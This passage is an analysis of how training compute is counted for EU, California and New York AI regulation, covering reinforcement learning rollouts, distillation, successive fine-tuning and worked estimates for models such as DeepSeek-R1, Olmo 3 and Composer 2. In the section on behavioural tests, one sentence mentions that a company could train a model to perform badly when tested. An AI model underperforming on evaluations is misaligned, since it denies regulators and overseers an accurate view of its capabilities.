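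Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that the Forum's exclusions create loopholes. They would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including evaluations, abandoned branches, data creation and training the teacher models used for distillation. They consider rejected versions part of the final model's development, because developers often train several and release the best. They also expect a narrow rule to lead developers to move work into exempt activities.

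They make two exceptions. The first is for open models and datasets that a developer obtains for free from others, because their compute is often impossible to trace and everyone else has access to them too. To stop a developer from exempting a half-finished model by releasing it, regulators could still count anything the developer released in, say, the previous six months. The European exemption for public data has no such safeguard.

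The second exception is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data. Casper and colleagues don't want accounting rules to discourage this work, and would require an auditable explanation of why it doesn't also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities.

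Counting everything would make the total harder to game, but developers would still have to make some judgements. A company's basic research may benefit ten later models, and Casper and colleagues accept that it will sometimes be unclear which project that research belongs to. They would require an itemised report so that regulators can at least see how the developer assigned the compute.

### One invented model under four standards

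Suppose a company trains two models, A with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and B with 2 × 10^24. It then starts a mixture-of-experts model from both sets of weights, trains it with another 2 × 10^24 and fine-tunes it with 10^24. It also uses 2 × 10^24 to generate text for this training, which it keeps private but could reuse for other models. Another 3 × 10^24 goes to experiments that it abandons. The table shows what each standard would count, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

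| Work | Commission, wide definition | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Training B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Training the combination | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generating private text | 2 | 0 | Not covered | 2 |
| Abandoned experiments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **11** | **7** | **9, or 11 with the text** | **14** |

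The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 10 in these units. The model is above the threshold under the rules used by the Commission and by Casper and colleagues, but below it under the rule used by Erben and colleagues. The Forum's brief does not settle whether the model is above or below. The highest total is twice the lowest, even when everyone agrees on how many operations the chips performed.

Small changes in what the company does, or in how it describes its work, also affect the totals:

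- If the company published the generated text, the Commission's total would fall from 11 to 9, below the threshold.
- If it averaged the weights of A and B instead of using them in a mixture-of-experts model, the total for Erben and colleagues would rise from 7 to 9, because A and B have no shared base.
- If it had downloaded B for free from another developer, Casper and colleagues would count 12 instead of 14. The Commission's annex has no exemption for open weights, although separate rules apply when one company modifies another's model.
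- If a third of the abandoned experiments had produced batches of text that the company compared with the ones it kept, a regulator could treat them as discarded samples, which would raise the Commission's total to 12.

By Erben and colleagues' count, the fine-tuning makes up about 14% of the total, so the company could leave it out of detailed tracking and report 6. Under the Commission's rule, an early estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 would be within the 30% margin of the true total, 1.1 × 10^25, but would put the model below the threshold.

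## Text generation inside training: DeepSeek-R1 and other models trained by reinforcement learning

The formula 6 × N × D suits a model that learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate the text it learns from, which can take up most of the chips' time. This generation is inference, but it is done only for training, and no user sees the result.

### One reinforcement learning step

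DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out long chains of working before it answers. DeepSeek made it by training the base version of DeepSeek-V3 further. In DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the supplement to a paper in *Nature*, the company divides each step of this training into four parts:

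1. The current model writes several answers to each question in a batch. Each answer is a rollout.
2. A reward model scores the answers where the task needs one. A reference copy of the model also processes them, so that the software can limit how far the new version drifts from the old one.
3. Ordinary programs score answers that have a checkable result, for example by running code or comparing a number with the known solution.
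4. The software updates the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The updated model then generates the next batch. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model in a similar way, generating 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers, per update.

The software compares each answer with the others for the same question by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though generating it took as much compute as any other. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all 16 attempts right in 44% of cases. Much of the research surveyed in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid this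 waste, for example by dropping questions that have become too easy.

Developers also can't keep reusing a stock of old answers, because the model changes with every update. Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70% to over 90% of each step's time. In their own tests, it took 49%, rising to 58% when the model wrote longer answers.

### What the usual formula misses

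Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters. Training on that token takes the usual 6N. The 6N includes a second forward pass, because the software that generates text doesn't keep the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

If the developer trains on only one in ten of the tokens it generates, the compute per trained token is 10 × 2N + 6N = 26N. The usual formula, applied to the training tokens, gives 6N, which is 23% of the total. More generally, if the developer keeps a share k of the generated tokens, the compute per trained token is 2N/k + 6N.

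| Share of generated tokens used for training | Operations per trained token | Part that 6 × N × D counts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8N | 75% |
| Half | 10N | 60% |
| One in ten | 26N | 23% |
| One in a hundred | 206N | 3% |

The reference copy adds another forward pass. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore uses 10N per rollout token for a method that trains on every rollout: 2N for generation, 2N for the reference copy and 6N for the update. Long answers also require additional compute for attention. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, an analysis from early 2025, estimates that generation with DeepSeek-V3's design takes 4N per token for answers of about 4,000 tokens, twice the 2N used above. Some developers train on each rollout more than once, which reduces generation's share of the total compute.

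Anyone who knows how many tokens the model generated can easily correct the formula. A verifier would have to ask for that number separately, since a count of training tokens doesn't include it and nobody can recover it from the finished model. The European Commission's rule on private synthetic data appears to require it.

### Why GPU-hours can mislead in the other direction

A hardware estimate includes generation, but it needs a utilisation figure, and utilisation is low during generation. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to reload the parameters from memory, along with stored results from the text so far. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the speed of this memory as the main limit on generation. In pre-training, by contrast, a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it loads the parameters.

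Differences in rollout length make this worse. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a small project that trained existing models further, rollouts for the larger model averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time. Generation took 81% to 87% of the time in a typical step of the main reinforcement learning stage.

The best published breakdown is for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists the H100 GPU-hours used in each stage. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, pre-training on 6 trillion tokens took 1,050,287 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning took 68,500 GPU-hours for generating text and 27,400 for updating the model on about 18.7 billion tokens.

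The two ways of counting give very different results:

- By 6 × N × D, pre-training took 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP and reinforcement learning 3.6 × 10^21, or 0.3% as much.
- By GPU-hours, reinforcement learning took 9% as much as pre-training. A verifier who assumed the same utilisation for both stages (about 31% of the 16-bit peak) would estimate 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP.

These estimates differ by a factor of 29, although nobody has misreported anything. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, so an honest developer could fail their concordance check if a regulator applied it to reinforcement learning alone.

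The true figure is somewhere in between. If the model trained on everything it generated, the total would be 8N FLOP per token, or 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is a utilisation of only 1.4% across all the chips involved. Discarded rollouts would raise both the total and the utilisation, but by how much is unknown because Morrison and colleagues list only the tokens used in updates.

Part of the waste came from the chips that performed the updates, which sat idle about 75% of the time waiting for new rollouts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, describes 20 groups of eight chips generating text and 8 groups training on it. Allowing for idle time, it puts the compute for inference at about 5 times that for training for the larger model, and about 14 times for the smaller one. The chip numbers and a similar idle share reproduce the 14, but the same calculation for the larger model gives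 10, so the 5 may be an error. These ratios compare busy chip time. If no rollouts are wasted, generation takes only a third as many operations as the update.

Morrison and colleagues estimate that the chips generating text drew about 600 watts each, nearly as much as in pre-training, while doing far less arithmetic. Energy use alone would therefore not be enough to determine how much arithmetic the chips did.

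### AlphaGo Zero and Tülu 3

The share of compute that goes to generation depends on the training method, and it was very high in AlphaGo Zero, an older system. According to figures from Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero's search for each move took about 540 times as much compute as training on that move, so a count of the training operations alone would have covered 0.2% of the total. The search was also a form of inference. The program ran its network on many possible future positions to find a better move than the network would have chosen alone, then trained the network to choose that move. A language model would have to generate about 1,600 tokens for every one it trained on to reach the same ratio.

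Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from Llama 3.1 405B, is at the other end of the range. Its post-training included preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Several models generated the answers, and GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, graded them. Erben and colleagues count 6N FLOP per token for the update and 2N for a reference copy, over 150 million tokens. The total is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 0.001% of the approximately 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model.

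That figure leaves out the compute used to generate and grade the answers, but this hardly matters when comparing the total with a threshold. Even if the developers had generated 100 tokens for each one they kept, using only models with 405 billion active parameters, generation would have taken 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.03% of the total. Grading would have to take thousands of times more compute than this to change the result.

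### DeepSeek-R1, estimated and disclosed

Outside estimates for DeepSeek-R1, made before DeepSeek published the cost, were much higher. Erben and colleagues divide its training into 80% pre-training and 20% later work. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written in 2025 with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, puts the reinforcement learning at one-fifth of the base model's pre-training compute.

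The one-fifth figure matches Epoch AI's earlier calculation for R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning before it made R1. Epoch AI assumed 8,000 steps, 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and an average of 4,000 tokens per answer, which comes to about 2 trillion tokens. At 8N FLOP per token, where N is the 37 billion active parameters, the total is 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI took the number of answers per step from an older DeepSeek project and called that number the largest source of uncertainty.

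DeepSeek published its figures on 17 September 2025, as The Daily Star's *DeepSeek spent $294,000 to train its popular AI model* reported. They are all for H800 chips:

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 |
| **Total** | **147,000** |

DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, and the additional work for R1 took about 5% as many, a quarter of the outside estimates. The $294,000 covers only this additional work and excludes experiments with a smaller model on other chips. At the same assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, V3 cost another $5.6 million.

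Given the GPU-hours, Epoch AI's estimate was too high. Epoch AI assumed a peak speed of 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, R1-Zero's chips could have performed at most 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If they had worked as efficiently as in V3's pre-training, the total would have been 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

It was probably far lower still. DeepSeek used 512 answers per update for the 32-billion-parameter model. If it did the same for R1-Zero, then 10,000 updates (about as many as its charts show) with 4,000-token answers would come to 20 billion tokens, a hundredth of what Epoch AI assumed. The total would be 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of pre-training, and the chips would have run at 1.7% of their 16-bit peak, close to the 1.4% for Olmo 3.

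Epoch AI had argued that a utilisation of around 5% of the 8-bit peak was unrealistically low. On these assumptions, R1-Zero ran at about 1%. Epoch AI therefore seems to have overestimated both the number of tokens and how efficiently the chips processed them. The two errors partly cancelled out in its cost estimate of about $1 million, which was three to four times too high.

The total also depends on whether R1-Zero's hours count toward R1. DeepSeek includes them, and some of R1-Zero's cleaned-up answers went into R1's training data. But R1 was trained from the base model, not from R1-Zero's parameters. A provider could try to classify R1-Zero as a parent model in distillation or as exploratory research, both of which the European Commission exempts. The additional work would then fall from 147,000 GPU-hours to 46,000. For R1 the difference is trivial compared with pre-training, but it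 would matter for a model whose developer used more compute at this stage.

### How large the share has become

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without affecting pre-training measurements. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does not depend on reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's own capability index, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 and its reasoning model o1 scored 142.5, although the two had almost the same pre-training loss, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

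Developers have disclosed the compute behind such gains for only a few models, and most of these developers are not among the largest.

| Model | Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (2024) | Probably under 10%, in FLOP | Inferred by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 5%, in GPU-hours (includes data creation) | Disclosed |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | About 9%, in GPU-hours | Disclosed |
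| Beam (2026) | About 220%, in GPU-hours | Calculated from disclosed chips and weeks |

The o1 figure is the weakest because Epoch AI compares o1 with the pre-training of GPT-4o, and it isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. There is no figure for how much of the total was reinforcement learning.

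Epoch AI also estimated in 2025 that compute for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. At that rate, compute that started at 5% of pre-training would have reached at least 12 times pre-training within a year, so the growth could not have lasted long.

Reinforcement learning can take more chip time than pre-training, as it did for Beam. Reflection used roughly 10,500 chips for about four weeks of reinforcement learning, or some 7 million GPU-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pre-training. If the chips achieved the same effective utilisation as in pre-training, 13% of peak, they performed about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the 3.3 × 10^24 for pre-training gives 1.06 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. If utilisation was 1.5%, as the calculations for Olmo 3 and R1-Zero suggest, the total would be only about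 4.2 × 10^24.

Reflection's chips are newer and its software is different, so both utilisation figures may be wrong. A verifier could narrow the range by asking how many tokens the model generated and how many it trained on.

Cluster records would include a lot of reinforcement learning that never went into a released model. Morrison and colleagues count about 1.4 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning across the Olmo 3 family, or 17% of the project's compute excluding data generation. About 115,000 of those hours went to the final runs. The rest went to failed runs and to experiments with scoring rules and settings, much of which a provider could leave out of the European total. An experimental run uses the chips for the same mixture of generation and updates as a final run.

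### Learning from another model's output

A developer can also train a model on text generated by a different model. In this method, called distillation, the model that generates the text is the teacher and the model trained on it is the student. Epoch AI identifies three sources of compute behind the student: training the student, training the teacher, and generating the examples. Developers and regulators commonly count only the student's training.

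The omitted generation compute can be as large as in reinforcement learning. If the teacher has ten times as many active parameters as the student, each token it processes takes 2 × 10N = 20N FLOP, where N is the student's size. Training the student on that token takes another 6N, so the total is again 26N, even if the developer discards none of the generated text.

The teacher's own training is usually much larger than either. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from its R1 work to train several smaller models, including one based on Llama 3.3 70B, and went through the examples two or three times. If the examples averaged 8,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, training the Llama 3.3 70B model on them took 5 to 8 × 10^21 FLOP. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based, took at least 400 times as much. The student's compute figure would exclude that pre-training, which the European Commission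 doesn't require it to include.

Adding the teacher's full training compute to every student's total would also cause problems, since one teacher can serve any number of students. Erben and colleagues also point out that there is no reliable way to measure how much of a teacher's compute contributes to better data. They would count the teacher's inference compute when the teacher supplies "soft labels", the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, but not when it supplies ordinary text. A developer could therefore get a lower total by saving the teacher's text instead of its probabilities, even if the teacher used the same amount of compute.

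If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may not be able to measure the compute used to generate the text. A customer who buys text from a closed model knows how many tokens it received but usually not the model's size, its design or the chips it ran on. Generating a trillion tokens would take 10^23 FLOP if the teacher had 50 billion active parameters and 10^24 if it had 500 billion. The developer can't use the hardware method either because, as Erben and colleagues note, it has no access to the machines.

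The invoice for a purchased dataset might provide a rough upper limit on the compute used to generate it. Epoch AI did a similar check on its estimate for R1-Zero, using DeepSeek's price of $1.10 per million tokens to reason that generating 2 trillion tokens should cost no more than $2.2 million. If chips rent for $2 an hour and the seller isn't charging less than its costs, $1 million worth of text took at most 500,000 GPU-hours to generate. At 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, that is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the true figure is probably much lower because generation uses chips inefficiently.

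Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o took about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, which it calls a relatively extreme case. The estimate depends on an assumption about GPT-4o's size, because the model is closed.

Developers sometimes collect model-written text without having requested it. DeepSeek says that it added no synthetic data to V3's pre-training, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may have learned from those answers, and neither company could say how much compute was used to generate them. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, so developers do not have to calculate that figure.

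It can also be hard to tell which model is the teacher and which is the student. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* quotes DeepSeek's statement that it transferred reasoning ability to V3 from "the DeepSeek-R1 series of models" during post-training. But the released R1 started from V3's base model and used some of V3's fine-tuning data. Adding up the full compute behind both models would therefore count some of the same work twice.

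## Fine-tuning and continued training of an existing model

A finished model can be trained further by its developer or by any other company that has its parameters. Another company benefits from the earlier training but often doesn't know how much compute that training used. Regulators have to decide whether the result is a new model and who should report its total training compute.

### Ways to train a finished model further

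Light fine-tuning adjusts a model on a small set of chosen examples, for example to make it follow a company's style. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, a few millionths of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

Continued pre-training applies the pre-training method to large amounts of new text, such as code or another language. For the same model, each additional trillion tokens takes 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A company can also run large-scale reinforcement learning on a base model that someone else trained, which adds the compute used to generate rollouts.

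Developers also keep updating models after release, sometimes without changing the product's name. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates make it increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified version of an old one.

### The European one-third rule

The European Commission treats further training differently depending on who does it. If the original provider does it, or pays someone else to, it is still the same model. In the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes all later development, before and after release. The provider therefore has to add the compute from further training to the model's existing total.

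Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could add more compute than the systemic-risk threshold for a whole model and still be under the one-third limit.

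Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the parameters, which can make it unclear who modified the model. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control over the parameters may be an important factor. That suggests the developer running the service would often count as the modifier.

The Commission chose a relative test because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so companies that modify large models would reach a fixed limit sooner. But a relative test treats models differently according to how much data they were trained on. A company that trains a model on another trillion tokens meets the test if the original training used 2 trillion tokens, but not if it used 20 trillion.

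If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (3.3 × 10^22) if it does not. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out the original figure. For example, a company modifying a model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP without systemic risk could add up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP if it knew the figure, but only 3.3 × 10^22 if it didn't.

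The section on modifiers has no test for the combined total, but under the annex, the training behind inherited weights counts toward a model's cumulative compute. Suppose a company adds 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24. The company passes the one-third test, so it is a provider, and the model's total of 1.21 × 10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold. If the company had added 2.9 × 10^24, the total would still be above the threshold, but the company would not normally be a provider.

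If a modifier becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk, its technical documentation only has to cover the modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training content only have to cover the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the duties that apply to such models.

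### Composer 2: most of the compute came later

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2. The launch post did not name a base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) later identified it as Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot had released openly. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot confirmed its role in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that described Cursor's access as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

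Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on text that was mostly code, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks resembling its customers' work. It tested this combination on copies of a smaller model, which received three different amounts of continued pre-training and then identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning.

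Cursor has not published a FLOP total for Composer 2. eWeek reported that Lee Robinson of Cursor said about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. If that is right, Cursor used about three times the base model's training compute, or about nine times the threshold in the one-third test.

Composer 2's total training compute would be four times that of the original model, Kimi K2.5. It would therefore exceed 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk, if training Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. With 32 billion active parameters, that corresponds to about 13 trillion training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Beam were all pre-trained on more tokens than that, so Composer 2 could well be above the threshold.

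These conclusions depend on what Robinson meant by compute. If he was comparing GPU-hours on similar chips, Cursor's share in FLOP could be much smaller, because chips perform far less arithmetic per hour when they generate rollouts. If Cursor used three times as many GPU-hours as Moonshot but at under a ninth of the utilisation, it would have used less than a third of Moonshot's FLOP. For Olmo 3, utilisation was about 22 times lower in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Cursor's continued pre-training was probably much more efficient than that, but Cursor has not said how it divided its compute between continued pre-training and reinforcement learning.

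It is also unclear whether rollouts count in the one-third test when the original model has no systemic risk. The narrow European definition then applies, and it covers only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates.

Checking the figure would require records from several places. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a training job spread over three regions. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the inference for reinforcement learning rollouts in the United States and Europe. After each training step, Cursor sent out only the parameter changes, which compressed to a few gigabytes. A verifier who inspected only the chips that updated the model would miss the rollouts.

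### Later training in California and New York

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds the compute used in the original training run to that used in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model. A model is a frontier model if the total exceeds 10^26 operations. Unlike the Commission, California sets no minimum size for a modification.

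The definition of a frontier developer is harder to apply. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second adds 2 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but it isn't clear whether the second company is a frontier developer:

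- On a strict reading, it is not, because it used only 2 × 10^25 operations itself. The first company isn't one either, so the frontier model has no frontier developer.
- On a broad reading, the second company is a frontier developer, because the law's way of counting includes the original training run, whoever carried it out.

The strict reading seems closer to the words "the person has used", but the broad reading makes better sense of a rule that explicitly adds up original and later training.

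Legal commentary does not settle who is responsible for a model that one company develops and another retrains. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative across initial training and later modifications, but that does not establish who is responsible for the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary of New York's nearly identical rule, describes the rule as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. As described, this exclusion does not cover companies that retrain those models.

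New York's original version went further by covering any model derived from a frontier model by distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law dropped this provision and a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million, and it adopted California's wording on later training almost unchanged.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so New York could argue that companies which deliberately divided up a training project, each training the model in turn, should be counted as one developer. California's definitions include no equivalent. Both states count affiliates' revenue toward the revenue limit for large developers, but neither law explicitly adds affiliates' compute to the developer's own.

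Both states require a new transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but neither defines the term. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide which modifications qualify, so they largely set their own standard. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the reports but don't have to explain how they decide.

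### A chain of five modifications

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it openly. Five other companies then modify it in turn, each adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to the previous version. The table shows how the rules apply at each step.

| Company | Total after its work | Compute added, relative to the model it received | EU, if it knows the earlier total | EU, if it cannot know or estimate it | California and New York |
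|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1 × 10^25 | 22% | Not a provider | Provider | Below 10^26 |
| Second | 1.3 × 10^25 | 18% | Not a provider | Depends on the model's status | Below 10^26 |
| Third | 1.5 × 10^25 | 15% | Not a provider | Depends on the model's status | Below 10^26 |
| Fourth | 1.7 × 10^25 | 13% | Not a provider | Depends on the model's status | Below 10^26 |
| Fifth | 1.9 × 10^25 | 12% | Not a provider | Depends on the model's status | Below 10^26 |

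The final total is nearly twice the European threshold for systemic risk, but no company that knows the earlier total adds enough computation to meet the one-third test. The result would be the same if each addition were measured against the first model, because each would be 22% of that model's computation. If the original provider had made the same five modifications, it would have had to notify the Commission at the first one.

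Under the fallback limits, the first company counts as a provider, since 2 × 10^24 is about 60 times the limit for a model without systemic risk. For the second company, the rule is circular, because choosing the right limit requires knowing the model's total compute, and the fallback exists for companies that don't know it. The total is now above 10^25, so the model arguably has systemic risk, which would raise the limit to 3.3 × 10^24 and leave the second company below it. The Commission's public list wouldn't help the second company see this unless somebody had already notified the Commission about the model. If the company assumed that an unlisted model had no systemic risk, it would conclude that it was a provider.

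In the United States, the whole chain stays below the threshold of 10^26 operations. If every figure were ten times larger, the model would pass the threshold at the first modification. None of the companies would be a frontier developer on the strict reading, because none used 10^26 operations itself, but all five modifiers would be on the broad reading. The wording might exclude the work of companies in the middle of the chain, since it refers to the original run and the modifications "the developer applies". That would reduce the fifth company's total from 1.9 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^26, which is still above the threshold.

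None of these rules clearly makes anyone responsible for tracking a model's total training compute as successive companies modify it. The original provider has to monitor its own training but not what others do with the model. A modifier needs the earlier total to apply the one-third test, but if its own training stays below that threshold, it has no duty as a provider to document the added compute for the next company. The US laws don't require the original developer to publish its compute.

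A company that modifies an existing model could try to reconstruct the total training compute by counting the parameters in the downloaded files, looking for the number of training tokens in the original developer's report, and asking each later company how much compute it added. Comparing the parameters of two versions might show that one came from the other, but not how much compute the change took.

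Each company could instead publish the total it inherited and the compute it added. Licences for open models, or the websites that host them, could require this. Errors in the inherited total would still carry over. The Commission's 30% margin on the original 9 × 10^24 is 2.7 × 10^24, more than any single company in the chain added.

### Measuring changes in behaviour instead

Compute is a practical test for modifications because a company can estimate it before starting and find out whether it will become a provider. Most companies that fine-tune a model can see immediately that they will use far less than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission expects few modifications to exceed that threshold at present but thinks the number may grow.

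However, a little training can change a model a great deal. DeepSeek turned V3's base version into the reasoning model R1 with about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3 had taken. Another company doing the same would not have met the one-third test. Some dangerous changes need even less compute. According to a California State Assembly summary, an earlier California bill defined "post-training modification" to include removing safeguards and giving a model access to tools, the latter of which may require no training.

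The alternative is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. The European Commission collection that contains Erben and colleagues' study also includes a framework for deciding, from changes in behaviour, whether a modified model counts as a new one. A behavioural test would be closer to the Commission's principle, since the guidelines use compute only as an indicator of significant change. It would also solve part of the problem of successive modifications, because a regulator could compare the fifth version directly with the original without knowing how much compute anyone had used.

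But the result would depend heavily on which tests the regulator chose. On CursorBench, a set of programming tasks built from the work of Cursor's engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Cursor's modified version, Composer 2, scored 61.3. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, only 0.7 points above the score Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5. The software used to run the model also affects the score. Kimi K2.5 scored only 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual when Cursor ran it in Cursor's own software.

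Small differences are also hard to distinguish from chance. If two models each answer about 60% of 500 questions correctly, a gap of up to about 6 percentage points could be random variation. Giving both models the same questions and repeating the tests would narrow this range but cost more. The regulator would also need access to both versions, and the tests would have to cover dangerous abilities that ordinary benchmarks leave out. A company that wanted to avoid becoming a provider could choose easy tests or train the model to perform badly when tested.

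A company also can't run a behavioural test until training is finished, so it could not know in advance which duties it would have. It would be reasonable to keep compute as the first test and add behavioural tests for modifications with an obvious potential for harm, such as those that remove safeguards or add skills useful for cyberattacks. The Commission's wording allows this because the one-third figure is only indicative, so a smaller modification could still count if it changed the model significantly.

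### When training does not stop

A single compute figure is easiest to report when a developer trains a model once and then releases it, but many models are no longer developed this way. A developer may release one version, continue training it on new data, and release another a few weeks later. It may also train several branches from the same saved copy, called a checkpoint, and discard some.

Model versions can be hard to separate even within one training job. In Cursor's system, the servers that generate rollouts can load new parameters partway through a rollout, so a single rollout may come from more than one version of the model. The developer has to choose which checkpoint to call a model, and that choice determines what the model's compute total covers.

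The European rule treats all later work by the same provider as part of one model, so the total can only grow. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and receives another 6 × 10^23 each month passes the threshold of 10^25 within four months. A company that trained three separate models from scratch, using 9 × 10^24 FLOP for each, would stay below the threshold despite using 2.7 × 10^25 in total. The rule therefore favours starting again over continuing, even if the new models are just as capable.

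It is also unclear when the count should end. Recital 111 refers to activities before deployment, while the guidelines call for providers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release. A provider could argue that training after the first release falls outside the recital. The US laws avoid this problem by including "any subsequent" training.

The guidelines do not specify which compute total a provider should use when it makes several versions of one base model. Suppose a provider trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then makes a programming version and a medical version with another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each. The training behind either version totals 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. But the guidelines treat both versions as part of the same model's lifecycle, and all the training together totals 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.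 For each version, this combined total includes compute used only to train the other.

A model's training history can be hard to reconstruct from product names, as with Cursor's Composer. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the May 2026 model as built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, with 25 times as many synthetic training tasks. This could mean that Cursor started again from Kimi K2.5 or continued from Composer 2, which also descends from it. If Cursor started again, the training that went only into Composer 2 did not contribute to the weights Composer 2.5 inherited.

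*Model Drop* (handyai newsletter, 2026) reported that Cursor's own training made up 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute, which would be 5.7 times the compute used to train the base model. The 85% could include or exclude the earlier work, so it does not settle the question either.

Ownership can change during a model's life too. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The two companies had already begun training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times more total compute. That model will have a clear starting point, at least until the companies begin updating it.

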